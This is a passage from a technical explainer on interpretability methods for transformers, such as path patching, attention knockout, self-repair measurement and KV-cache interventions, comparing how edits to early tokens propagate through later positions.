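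All later positions can respond to the restored state, so the map doesn't show which route the information takes. Meng and colleagues proposed that attention in the high layers copies the information to the last token. Their map is consistent with that proposal, but it would also be consistent with the information first passing through the words in between, *is* and *in*.

A follow-up experiment blocked some routes by restoring the same states while freezing the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then stopped helping, while restoring one in the higher layers helped almost as much as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead of the MLP outputs did not produce this pattern. The prediction apparently depends on how the middle-layer MLPs process the subject. However, all of the frozen outputs were at the subject's own position,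 so the experiment doesn't show which later tokens the information passes through.

### Path patching, pass by pass

Path patching applies the same trick across columns. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to work out how GPT-2 small completes *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*. The researcher picks a sender, which is an attention head whose output will change, and a receiver, which is an input to some later head or the final hidden state. The method also needs a second prompt, here the same sentence with three unrelated names. It then takes four passes:

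1. Run the new prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt. Freeze every other attention head at its original output, but let the MLPs respond. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with the sender back to normal. Give the receiver the recorded input and let everything after it respond. Compare the output with that of pass 2.

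Freezing in pass 3 removes every route from sender to receiver that goes through another head. Since only attention moves information between positions, this also removes any route through a third token.

A head at an early token writes its output only at that token's position, so its output reaches a later head through the keys and values at that position. To test such a link, the researcher can choose a head at the second *John* as the sender and the value that a later head at the final *to* reads from that *John* as the receiver.

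With this setup, Wang and colleagues found four heads at the second *John* that mattered to a group of heads at *to*. Two of the four attend to the first *John*, and the other two attend to the word after it, *went*. They found that the second pair depends on heads at *went* that attend mainly to the previous token and so record that it was *John*. The four heads use this record, or the first *John* itself, to detect the repetition. The heads at *to*, which give about half of their attention on average to the second *John*, read the result there and steer the final heads away from *John*. The final heads then copy the remaining name, *Mary*. Along this route, the first *John* affects the prediction only through the second *John*, which it reaches either directly or through *went*.

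Wang and colleagues also tested what information the route carries. They replaced the outputs of the repetition-detecting heads with outputs from sentences in which the position information was different. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they got by patching the heads at *to* directly. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place produced less than 8% of that drop. The repetition-detecting heads therefore mostly pass on where the earlier *John* was, rather than which name it was.

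Path patching measures more than the connection itself, because everything after the receiver can respond in pass 4. The result reflects a direct effect on the receiver followed by the receiver's total effect on the output. The method also ignores dependence among similar heads. Some of the name-copying heads depend on earlier ones, and when that mattered, Wang and colleagues went back to ordinary patching.

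In the customer-service example, the status field would be the sender and the last position would be the receiver. Li's test refreshed the field and froze all the states between it and the decision. That was a coarse version of the same method, with the field's whole column as the sender.

### Testing any set of paths

A sender and a receiver cover one hop, but a route such as *John*, *went*, *John*, *to* has several. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

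$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. They give each path its own copy:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. The researcher tests the claim that the path through both layers is unimportant by setting $x_3$ to a different input and keeping the other three unchanged. If the claim is right, the output stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this is a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

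They score a claim by replacing the input on every path it calls unimportant, and comparing the average change in output with the change from replacing the input on all paths:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change from replacing the unimportant paths}}{\text{change from replacing all paths}}$$

A full-size model has too many paths to list individually, so researchers have to make claims about groups of paths, such as all those that pass through a particular attention head.

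Scoring paths instead of tokens avoids double counting, but paths can still interact. If two paths carry the same signal, corrupting only one of them doesn't change the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction, a simple kind of copying. After *Nathan and Mary went to the store. N*, GPT-2 gives *athan* a high probability. The standard explanation involves two heads. At *athan*, the first head records that the previous token was *N*. At the later *N*, the second head uses that record to find *athan* and copy it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this explanation in a small two-layer attention-only model, on 100,000 web texts. A score of 0% meant that the explanation did no better than assuming the copying heads don't matter, and 100% meant that it reproduced the model's loss on every token.

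Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the standard explanation scored 28%, rising to 49% when they also allowed the copying heads to use what first-layer heads had computed from the tokens in question. They then tested the copying heads' three inputs separately. With the extra paths, the score rose from 64% to 86% for values and from 49% to 73% for queries, but only from about 53% to 56% for keys. According to the standard explanation, the key at *athan* needs to contain only the previous token. The researchers concluded that tokens further back also contribute to it. Even in a two-layer model, then, the state at *athan* depends on more earlier tokens than the standard explanation allows.

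### Cutting the link between two positions

Attention knockout is useful when a researcher wants to know whether one position reads another but doesn't need to know which heads are involved. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the researcher sets the score between position B's query and position A's key to minus infinity. The weight on A becomes zero, and the other weights grow in proportion so that they still sum to one. If B had weights of 0.5 on A, 0.3 on a second token and 0.2 on a third, they become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The researcher usually does this for all heads over a range of layers. A can still affect B indirectly, because B can read other positions that read A.

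A knockout stops B from receiving any information directly from the status field, whichever word is there, whereas freezing B after changing *pending* to *shipped* leaves it with information from *pending*. A knockout needs only one prompt because it requires no edit, but it can't show how the output would differ if the word were different. If the prediction stays the same after the knockout, either it didn't depend on the field's information or that information reached B through other tokens. In Li's experiment, the information had already reached later tokens, so cutting the link from the field to the last position would probably have changed little.

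Another drawback is that a knockout increases the weight on everything else B reads. Wang and colleagues had a related problem when they removed whole heads: setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences with other names, which removed the information about the names but kept the grammar.

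Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, use a similar method for links between positions. They keep the link from position A to position B, but when B attends to A, they give B A's keys and values from a prompt in which random words replace the content. All other positions get A's real keys and values, and B's query is unchanged.

| Operation | What B gets from A | What other positions get from A |
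|---|---|---|
| Edit A and freeze B's states | What it got before the edit | The edited content |
| Attention knockout | Nothing, and B's other weights grow | The real content |
| Key and value replacement | Content from another prompt | The real content |

### Circuits between positions

Bakalova and colleagues used these replacements to study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with a country without its capital. They treated each input, output and separator as one node, and asked which links between nodes the model needs. They worked mostly on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google.

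They started with the simplest proposal from earlier research, in which each output reads its own input, and the final separator reads all the outputs and the last country. They cut every other link between positions. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three of the five tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, naming capitals and capitalizing words.

Bakalova and colleagues restored the missing links between examples by letting inputs read earlier inputs and outputs read earlier outputs. With the smallest adequate set of these links for each task, the model recovered at least 90% of its accuracy with ten examples. The same links were also enough in the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions. An example's state may therefore already contain information from earlier examples when the final separator reads it. A test that corrupted the first example and froze the rest would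 miss any effect carried this way.

The effect was larger when the examples were ambiguous. Some English verbs, such as *put* and *spread*, have the same present and past form, so they fit both a past-tense task and a copying task. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the full model was still 95% accurate, but the simple proposal was only 56% accurate, compared with 93% on ordinary verbs. Adding links between neighboring examples raised its accuracy to 68%, and a larger set of links that also used the separators raised it to about 90%.

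Bakalova and colleagues then tested which examples' activations had changed in response to the other examples. When they replaced the activations that reached the final separator from the ambiguous examples with activations from prompts containing only one kind of verb, accuracy hardly changed. When they did the same for the unambiguous examples, accuracy fell sharply, even if the replacements came from prompts in which every verb was unambiguous. The activations of the unambiguous examples apparently carried information that ambiguous examples were present, and the model needed this information to answer correctly.

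Each link was cut at every head and layer at once, so these graphs show which positions need to exchange information but not in which layers. A separate analysis found that examples mostly exchange information in the lower half of the model, and that the final separator mostly collects it in the middle and upper layers. The graphs also show which links are enough, but not whether other links could have worked instead.

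### Scoring connections separately at each position

Bakalova and colleagues chose groups of links by hand. Automatic methods score every connection in the model, but they usually add up each connection's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors this causes. If a connection scores +5 at one position and −4 at another, the sum is only 1, and the connection looks unimportant. A connection that scores 0.5 at each of 20 positions totals 10 and outranks one that scores 6 at the single position where it matters.

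To see how often this happens, they ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the *Mary and John* task in different ways and compared the top 1% of each ranking. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the list. Ranking by the total over positions instead of the largest score at any position changed 17.5%. In both comparisons, using the same method on different samples of prompts changed less than 4% of the list.

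Their own method uses a gradient approximation to patching to score each connection separately for every pair of positions. It distinguishes the value, key and query, which shows whether an early token matters because of what a later token copies from it or because it affects which positions the later token attends to. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary ones and matched the model's behavior about as well.

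Averaging scores by position only makes sense if each position plays the same role in every prompt. In *The war lasted from 1453 to 14*, the subject is the second token, but a longer subject such as *Black Plague* takes up more than one position and shifts every later token. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same ordered spans, such as subject, verb and starting year. They add up the scores within each span and average these sums over prompts. A language model can write the schema, and it did better when given a list of the tokens to which the studied model was most sensitive. With the list, it separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-designed schema did, instead of putting all four in one span.

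The schemas have to list their spans in the same order for every prompt, which rules out a lot of ordinary text. Scores of opposite sign can still cancel within a span, because the method adds them. Putting each important token in its own span should reduce the cancellation.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) later measured cancellation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after *A B C D … A B C* the right answer is *D*. Adding up signed scores over positions canceled 7% to 13% of the total absolute score. This share of the total score isn't directly comparable to the seemingly larger effect that Haklay and colleagues found, which was a share of the top-ranked connections, because a small loss can push a connection off a short list. The copying task also leaves less to cancel,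 because 64% to 74% of the absolute score was at the position of the prediction.

### What is lost when attention patterns are frozen

It is also possible to freeze only where each token looks, while what it finds there may change. Suppose position $i$ puts weight $\alpha_{ij}$ on position $j$ and takes in the value $v_j$. An edit can change both, so the change in what $i$ receives has three parts:

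$$\Delta\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta\alpha_{ij}\, v_j + \sum_j \Delta\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta v_j$$

The first part comes from new content read with the old attention weights, the second from old content read with the new attention weights, and the third from both changes together. Freezing the attention pattern keeps only the first part.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the actual run to build attribution graphs, which show how the tokens of a prompt lead to an output. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs made of features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognizable concept. Arrows in the graph run from tokens to features, between features, and from features to the output. Freezing makes the computation between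 features linear, so the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

The graphs therefore leave out any influence a token has by changing later tokens' attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt *The National Digital Analytics Group (N*, which it completes with *DAG*. Their graph showed almost no influence from *National* on the answer. They suspect the word works mainly through attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. A researcher who ranked tokens with such a graph could easily dismiss *National*.

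Induction is a clearer case. Given *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts *Sally*. The graph traces this prediction to the earlier *Sally*, but it doesn't show that the model attended to it because the preceding word was *Aunt*. Changing the first *Aunt* to *Uncle* would presumably weaken the prediction, but the graph gives little reason to expect this. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph showed that the model answered *B* because of features near option B, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that they had found many prompts for which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

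Interventions on the original model test the graphs. Each intervention changes a group of features, usually by reversing the sign of its activation over a range of layers. Later features and the output should then change as the graph predicts. For *36+59*, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, while the features for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact. This agrees with a graph that has separate paths for the last digit and for the size. Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first.

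They also compared how the original model and the substitute model used for the graph responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This growth matters for measuring a token's effect on much later tokens, because that effect may take many layers to develop.

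Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed in the interventions, as they did in the graphs. These tests can therefore reveal a wrong arrow but not an effect that runs through changes in attention. To measure that effect, one has to make the same change twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free, and compare the results.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, made that comparison for refusal. They added a vector to the hidden states of three chat models to make them refuse harmless requests, or subtracted it to make them answer harmful ones. For each new token, they ran the model without steering and saved its attention weights, then ran it again with steering, using the saved weights. They measured the share of replies in which the model didn't refuse.

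Freezing the attention weights changed the share of harmful requests answered by 8.83 percentage points on average, compared with normal steering. The largest change was in Llama 3.2 3B, where the share fell from 85% to 70%. Freezing the values instead changed the share by 64 points. Most of the steering effect came from the first part of the equation above, new content read with old weights.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't establish that freezing attention is usually harmless, because they tested only refusal and added the vector at every position, including each newly generated token. Later tokens were therefore affected without having to attend to an edited one. When a researcher edits a single token, the effect has to reach other tokens through attention, and in tasks like induction the edit may matter mainly because it changes where those tokens attend.

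### Skipping a layer for early tokens only

All of these methods require the researcher to choose heads, links or features. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, isolated the whole effect on later tokens without choosing any. They pick a position in a text as a boundary. At that position and all earlier ones, they skip one layer, so that layer leaves the hidden states unchanged. After the boundary, the model runs normally, and they measure changes only there. Any change they find must have come from the earlier positions through attention.

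They ran this on ten math word problems with Llama 3.1 70B. For each skipped layer, they recorded the largest relative change in what each higher layer added to the hidden states after the boundary. Skipping layers in the first half of the model had clear effects, but skipping layers in the second half had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. When they skipped those same second-half layers at all positions, though, the model's predictions changed about as much as they did for earlier layers. The second half seems to work mostly on the prediction at the current position and to add little that later tokens use.

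Ten math problems are a small sample, but Csordás and colleagues reported the largest change over all positions and problems rather than an average, which could have obscured a few strongly affected tokens. The finding also fits Li's result that later tokens held the answer about a third of the way through the model's layers.

The boundary test changes many tokens at once, but Csordás and colleagues also tested single tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an average state that carried no specific information, let the model continue, and measured the change in its predictions for the answer. In an arithmetic problem, replacing a token's state affected these predictions up to about the middle of the model and very little after that. Replacements in the second half also had little effect in a question that required two steps of reasoning, though the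 pattern was less clear. Both results give reason to be wary of null results from late-layer edits.

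## Do later tokens repair the damage or keep what was removed?

If a researcher edits the status field and the model still cancels the order, the field may not matter. But another part of the model may have compensated for the edit, or later tokens may already have copied the status or the decision that follows from it. In either of these cases, an important token looks unimportant. To see its importance, the researcher has to keep the rest of the model from responding to the edit if the model compensates, but let it respond if later tokens hold a copy.

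### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed compensation when they removed attention heads. In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy *Mary* to the output in GPT-2 small and found that other heads, which they called backups, took over much of the work. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as a difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

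The first term is the change in the correct token's logit when the researcher replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text and lets later components respond. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5, and replacing its output reduces that contribution to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. In the terms used earlier, this is the total effect minus the direct effect.

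McGrath and colleagues had measured the same thing for whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of a middle layer at the last position, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

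A score can be positive even when no backup took over. McGrath and colleagues found that some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, and lower it less when an earlier layer stops promoting that prediction. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the formula gives a repair of $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they found that a few neurons often account for much of it.

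Normalization can produce apparent repair too. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final state by a factor $S$ that reflects the state's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the state, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

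If the logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the removed direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The formula gives a repair of 0.19, even though no component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure rough.

No fixed percentage can correct for self-repair. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, the amount of self-repair for the same head varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda also point out that replacing one head's output can put the model in a state that no real text would produce, and some self-repair may just be a side effect of that.

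### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

A backup that does nothing until something else fails is invisible to a test that removes one component at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, construct a case in which a dormant backup and a useless component get the same value from every score based on single components in the intact model. Their method needs a known set $S$ of primary components. It removes that set, then measures how much more each remaining component $u$ now matters:

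$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits after removing the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the model's output probabilities. A component that matters equally with and without $S$ scores zero. The underlying change in $u$'s effect is the sum of all of $u$'s interactions with $S$, so the researcher doesn't have to test every combination.

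Gong and colleagues tested the method on the *Mary and John* task, where the backup heads are already known. Removing the three main name-copying heads lowered the correct name's logit lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method scored a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads, at similar depths and with similar damage, the figure was 40%, no better than guessing. The score apparently depends on which heads are removed, not only on how badly the model is damaged.

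They then removed the main heads while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had repaired part of the damage. Freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads (with a large spread). Vaidyanathan and colleagues had found little sign of this response in three of four backups, perhaps partly because the two groups disabled the heads in different ways.

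The evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In twelve further tests by Gong and colleagues, the score and the measured repair agreed in direction eleven times, but their rank correlation averaged only 0.12. In each of eight other models, the heads that the method selected completed a copying circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the model's next-strongest copying heads in only five.

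### Repair higher up the column, or in another column

The self-repair formula covers only the position of the prediction, because only components there directly affect the next token. It therefore measures repair by later layers. But the head experiments don't show whether the states at *said that* can make up for damage to the state at *nurse*.

A model can also process the same token through alternative sets of layers. Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of layers that have to process the name in *The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is* for the model to answer *German*. They gave the skipped layers states from a prompt about Bill Gates so that later tokens couldn't get useful information from those layers. For most facts, they found at least one other set of layers that worked, usually deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses. If disabling one layer at the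 name has no visible effect, another layer at the same name may have compensated.

In the closest experiment on repair across positions, *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models still reach the right answer with part of the prompt corrupted. They trained two small attention-only transformers, with 4 and 10 layers, to continue number sequences such as *2, 4, 6, 8*, using only clean sequences. They then tested these models with 10% to 90% of the positions blanked or replaced with other numbers. They also tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, commonsense questions and reading comprehension, after deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences.

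To see where the corruption mattered, they ran the corrupted prompt and patched in clean activations, at the corrupted positions in one test and at the untouched positions in another. At the first layer of the 10-layer model, the effect per position was about 20 times larger at corrupted positions. By the fourth or fifth layer the pattern had reversed, and patching the corrupted positions did almost nothing. In the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the position of the prediction. The pretrained models showed the same shift from corrupted to clean positions, at a depth that varied by task. (Garg and Beck could run this test there only for replaced and misspelled words, because patching needs prompts that line up token by token.)

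The crossover shows when the consequences of the corruption had moved to other positions, much as Meng and colleagues' map did for noise on a subject's name. It doesn't show that later tokens repaired the damage. Giving the untouched positions clean activations would change nothing if the corruption hadn't reached them, so a large effect there means that their states had already changed. Garg and Beck also averaged the absolute size of the changes, which doesn't distinguish help from harm. Part of the 20-fold gap at the start is expected, because after one layer the untouched positions have had only one chance to take in anything from their neighbors.

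The state at the position of the prediction gives better evidence of recovery. In the 10-layer model, this state kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the clean run at every layer when the answer was right, but the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when the answer was wrong. In the pretrained models, the similarities for right and wrong answers were often much closer together.

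Even so, a right answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model reconstructed what was missing. If someone blanks the 6 in *2, 4, 6, 8, 10*, the model can still work out the rule from the other numbers and predict 12 without recovering the 6. This redundancy makes it hard to attribute recovery from a corrupted prompt to any particular token.

### What later tokens keep

Copying is easier to demonstrate. Li also showed that later tokens held the decision about the order, not just the word. Li left the status field alone and changed one word of the rule so that the right action flipped. Copying the later states from the flipped run into the original run carried over the whole decision (0.998 to 1.009 of the flip), while copying the state of the changed rule word carried over none of it. The status was identical in both runs, so the later states could not merely have been repeating it. A few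 positions, disproportionately punctuation marks and line breaks, carried most of the decision. The eight most influential positions carried 0.74 to 0.79 of it, and eight random ones carried at most 0.035.

Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, asked how much a later passage retains from an earlier one after the earlier one is removed. In one of their sequences, an early event states that register S is online, and a later event states only that *M mirrors S*. After the model processes both, they drop the first event from the KV cache and ask about M. The remaining text doesn't state whether M is online. They compare this run with one in which the dropped event said *offline* and all the other words were the same.

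Among pairs of runs in which Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gave different answers, the answer followed the dropped event in 99 pairs and contradicted it in none. In a repeat with 256 pairs, the two runs gave different answers in 131, so the dropped event made no difference to the answer in about half the pairs.

The copies have limited capacity. The model recovered a two-way state such as *online* or *offline* well, but its accuracy fell toward chance with four or eight options, and it never recovered a three-digit number. Accuracy also depended on how the later event was worded. When the wording was that an alert flag *was made consistent with* a check result, Qwen3-8B recovered the result 94% of the time. With *was written from*, it did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the stored states, could still read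 the right value almost perfectly under every wording. The later tokens therefore contain more information than the model's answers show, and the probe's accuracy overestimates how much of it the model uses.

### Hiding a record, rebuilding the cache, compacting it

The same problem arises when someone wants a model to forget an outdated fact. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this, and so distinguishes between information the model gets directly from a record and information it gets through later tokens.

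In one of their examples, the prompt says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien, that Mignola works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then changes the creator to Stanton. "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" now has the answer Pixar, while the same question about the earlier records has the answer Dark Horse Comics. The researcher wants to remove the old creator record, and can do so in three ways:

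- Hide the record. The question and answer can no longer attend to it, but the states of all later tokens stay as they were, computed with the record in view.
- Hide the record and rebuild the later states. The model processes everything after the record again without access to it, with each token at its original position.
- Hide the record and compact the cache. The program deletes the record's entries and closes the gap by adjusting the position information in later keys, but keeps the contents of the later states.

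Compaction serves as a control. Deleting text normally changes both the later states and their positions, and compaction changes only the positions. Zhou and colleagues ran all three on 600 cases, 200 each with chains of two, three and four facts. These are the percentages of right answers to the question about the earlier records:

| Model | Everything readable | Record hidden | Hidden, later states rebuilt | Hidden, cache compacted |
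|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |

Rebuilding lowered accuracy by 19.8 to 41.3 percentage points more than hiding alone did. Compaction changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. This extra loss therefore comes from the contents of the later states, not from moving them.

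We can also use the table to measure the record's importance. Qwen3-4B loses 55.5 points when the record and every trace of it in later states are removed, but only 14.2 when the record is just hidden. Across the three models, hiding alone produces 22% to 28% of the full loss. A researcher who cut the link between the record and the question, as in an attention knockout, would miss roughly three quarters of the record's contribution.

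The later states apparently preserve the connection between facts. In 520 of the 600 cases, the old answer still appeared somewhere in the remaining text, as *Dark Horse Comics* does in the example. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the old records and processed the shortened text from scratch, almost all of the net loss in historical accuracy came from those cases, because the model had lost the link that identified the name as the answer. The model was not simply recalling real-world facts from training, because hiding kept its advantage on questions that the models got wrong without a prompt to consult.

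The surviving copies interfere with the new answer. Rebuilding raised accuracy on the current question by about 7 points in Qwen3-4B and 12 in Qwen3-32B, but Llama's gain of 3 points was too small to distinguish from chance. *KVEraser* (2026) tries to counteract such copies without rebuilding. It replaces the erased text's states with learned ones and reuses the rest of the cache. The reused states still reflect the erased text, so the method can aim only to make the model behave as if the text had never been there.

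Some outcome measures can hide the damage. In another task, Zhou and colleagues gave a duration as *12 hours*, then updated it to *18* and told the models to use the earlier unit. Hiding the first record strengthened the preference for the new answer over the old one in all eight models they tested, so the edit was a success by that measure. But six gave fewer complete answers, because they dropped the unit, got it wrong or failed to stop writing. Qwen3-32B answered 36 of 60 questions completely with the record hidden, but only 3 of 60 when the researchers deleted the record and recomputed the cache. The later states had therefore kept the unit in usable form in some cases but not all.

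### The layers where both copies work

Information moves between positions over several layers, and for some of them both the original position and the later ones may hold enough of it. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, measured this overlap in models that read a picture as a block of image tokens, followed by a question as text tokens. They blurred, darkened or added noise to a photograph until the model got the question wrong. Then, one layer at a time, they restored the clean states of either all the image tokens or all the text tokens after them.

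Restoring the image tokens recovers the answer in the lower layers, but not beyond a certain layer. Restoring the text tokens works only once they have taken in the relevant information from the image. These ranges overlap in what Bhutani and colleagues call a redundancy band, where restoring either set of tokens is enough to recover the answer. Across seven models, the layer at which image restoration stopped working depended mainly on the model and hardly at all on the kind of damage. In the five models where they also tried to decode the answer from the internal states, they could still do so after the layer at which restoring the image tokens stopped helping.

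They also point out that two interventions on a single edited token should be equivalent. The first corrupts the edited token's state at layer $\ell$ in the clean run. The second restores the states of all later tokens at layer $\ell$ in the corrupted run. The tokens before the edit are the same in both runs, so both interventions produce the same states at layer $\ell$, and the model must give the same output. If editing the word changes the answer but corrupting its state at layer $\ell$ does not, then by that layer the later tokens already hold enough to produce the answer, which makes the null result evidence of a copy.

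### Telling compensation from copying

Freezing the later states gives different results in the two cases:

| Why the edit seems to do nothing | Later states frozen at unedited values | Later states recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the model compensates | Large change | Small change |
| Later states hold a copy | Small change | Large change |
| Later words repeat the information | Small change | Small change |
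| The token doesn't matter | Small change | Small change |

Gong and colleagues' backup heads match the first row, since freezing them exposed damage that they would otherwise have compensated for. Li's status field matches the second. Freezing can't separate the last two rows, because repeated words (including any that a model writes when it restates an idea in its reasoning) survive both treatments, so the researcher has to edit the repetition too. Real cases can also combine rows, when later states hold a partial copy and also respond to the damage.

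A more direct test is to intervene at two sites, separately and together. The researcher edits the source and resets a later position to a state from before it had settled on its answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026, not the group that studied cached records) ran this test in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, using small looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly. The prompt describes a simple machine and gives it a series of inputs, and the model has to report the machine's new state and output at each one. The answer for the sixteenth input first appears on the sixteenth loop, the next one on the seventeenth, and so on. A simulator can calculate the right continuation from any state, so the researchers know what a successful edit should produce.

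They took two runs with the same machine and the same later inputs, but with the machine in different states at position 16. After loop 20 of the first run, when position 17 had long since settled on its answer, they intervened. The edit replaced the vector at position 16 with the one that the second run had there at loop 16. The reset returned position 17 to its own vector from loop 16. After one more loop, they checked whether position 17 gave the answer that follows from the second run's state. These are the averages for six models trained to get every position right, on 242 pairs of runs:

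| Intervention | New answer at position 17 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Edit position 16 | 0% |
| Reset position 17 | 26.17% |
| Both | 94.56% |

The interaction is $94.56 - 0 - 26.17 + 0 = 68.39$ percentage points. The edit alone would suggest that position 16 has no influence on position 17. With the reset as well, the result is 94.56%, nearly the same as the 94.63% the researchers got by making the edit at loop 16, before position 17 had settled.

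The reset can distinguish a stored answer from one that the model keeps repairing. If position 17 had been restoring its old answer from intact material elsewhere in the prompt, that answer should have come back after the reset. Position 17 gave the new answer instead, which suggests that its own settled state had been keeping the edit from taking effect.

The reset lowers accuracy by itself, though, so the result for both changes has to be compared with the result for the reset alone. In pairs where the machine was in the same state in both runs, and the right answer was therefore the same, resetting position 17 cut accuracy from 100% to 25%. The form of the inserted vector also mattered. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues took it from loop 20 of the second run instead of loop 16, the edit and reset together gave only 26.31%, no better than the reset alone, even though the model's output layer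 could decode the right answer from that vector every time. A failed two-site test may therefore mean only that the inserted state was in a form that the later position couldn't use.

These were tiny models on an artificial task, and the test covered one position and one further step. An ordinary transformer has no earlier loop to return to, but the experiment on cached records comes close to the same design. Hiding the record is the edit, and rebuilding the later states is the reset. Rebuilding them with nothing hidden would reproduce the same states, so the reset alone does no damage. Qwen3-4B's accuracy is then 88.2% with neither change, 74.0% with the record hidden, 88.2% with a rebuild alone and 32.7% with both. The interaction is −41.3 points, which equals the accuracy that rebuilding removed when the record was hidden.

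## How is the effect measured when the model writes the later text itself?

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A researcher who changes one step can keep the later steps as they were (fixed text) or have the model write them again (regenerated text).

The two tests can give very different results. Suppose that a model reads the status of an order, writes one of two sentences about it, and then either cancels the order or denies the request. These probabilities are invented:

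| Status | Next sentence | Chance that the model writes it | Chance that it then denies the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pending* | *It is still in the warehouse* | 0.95 | 0.02 |
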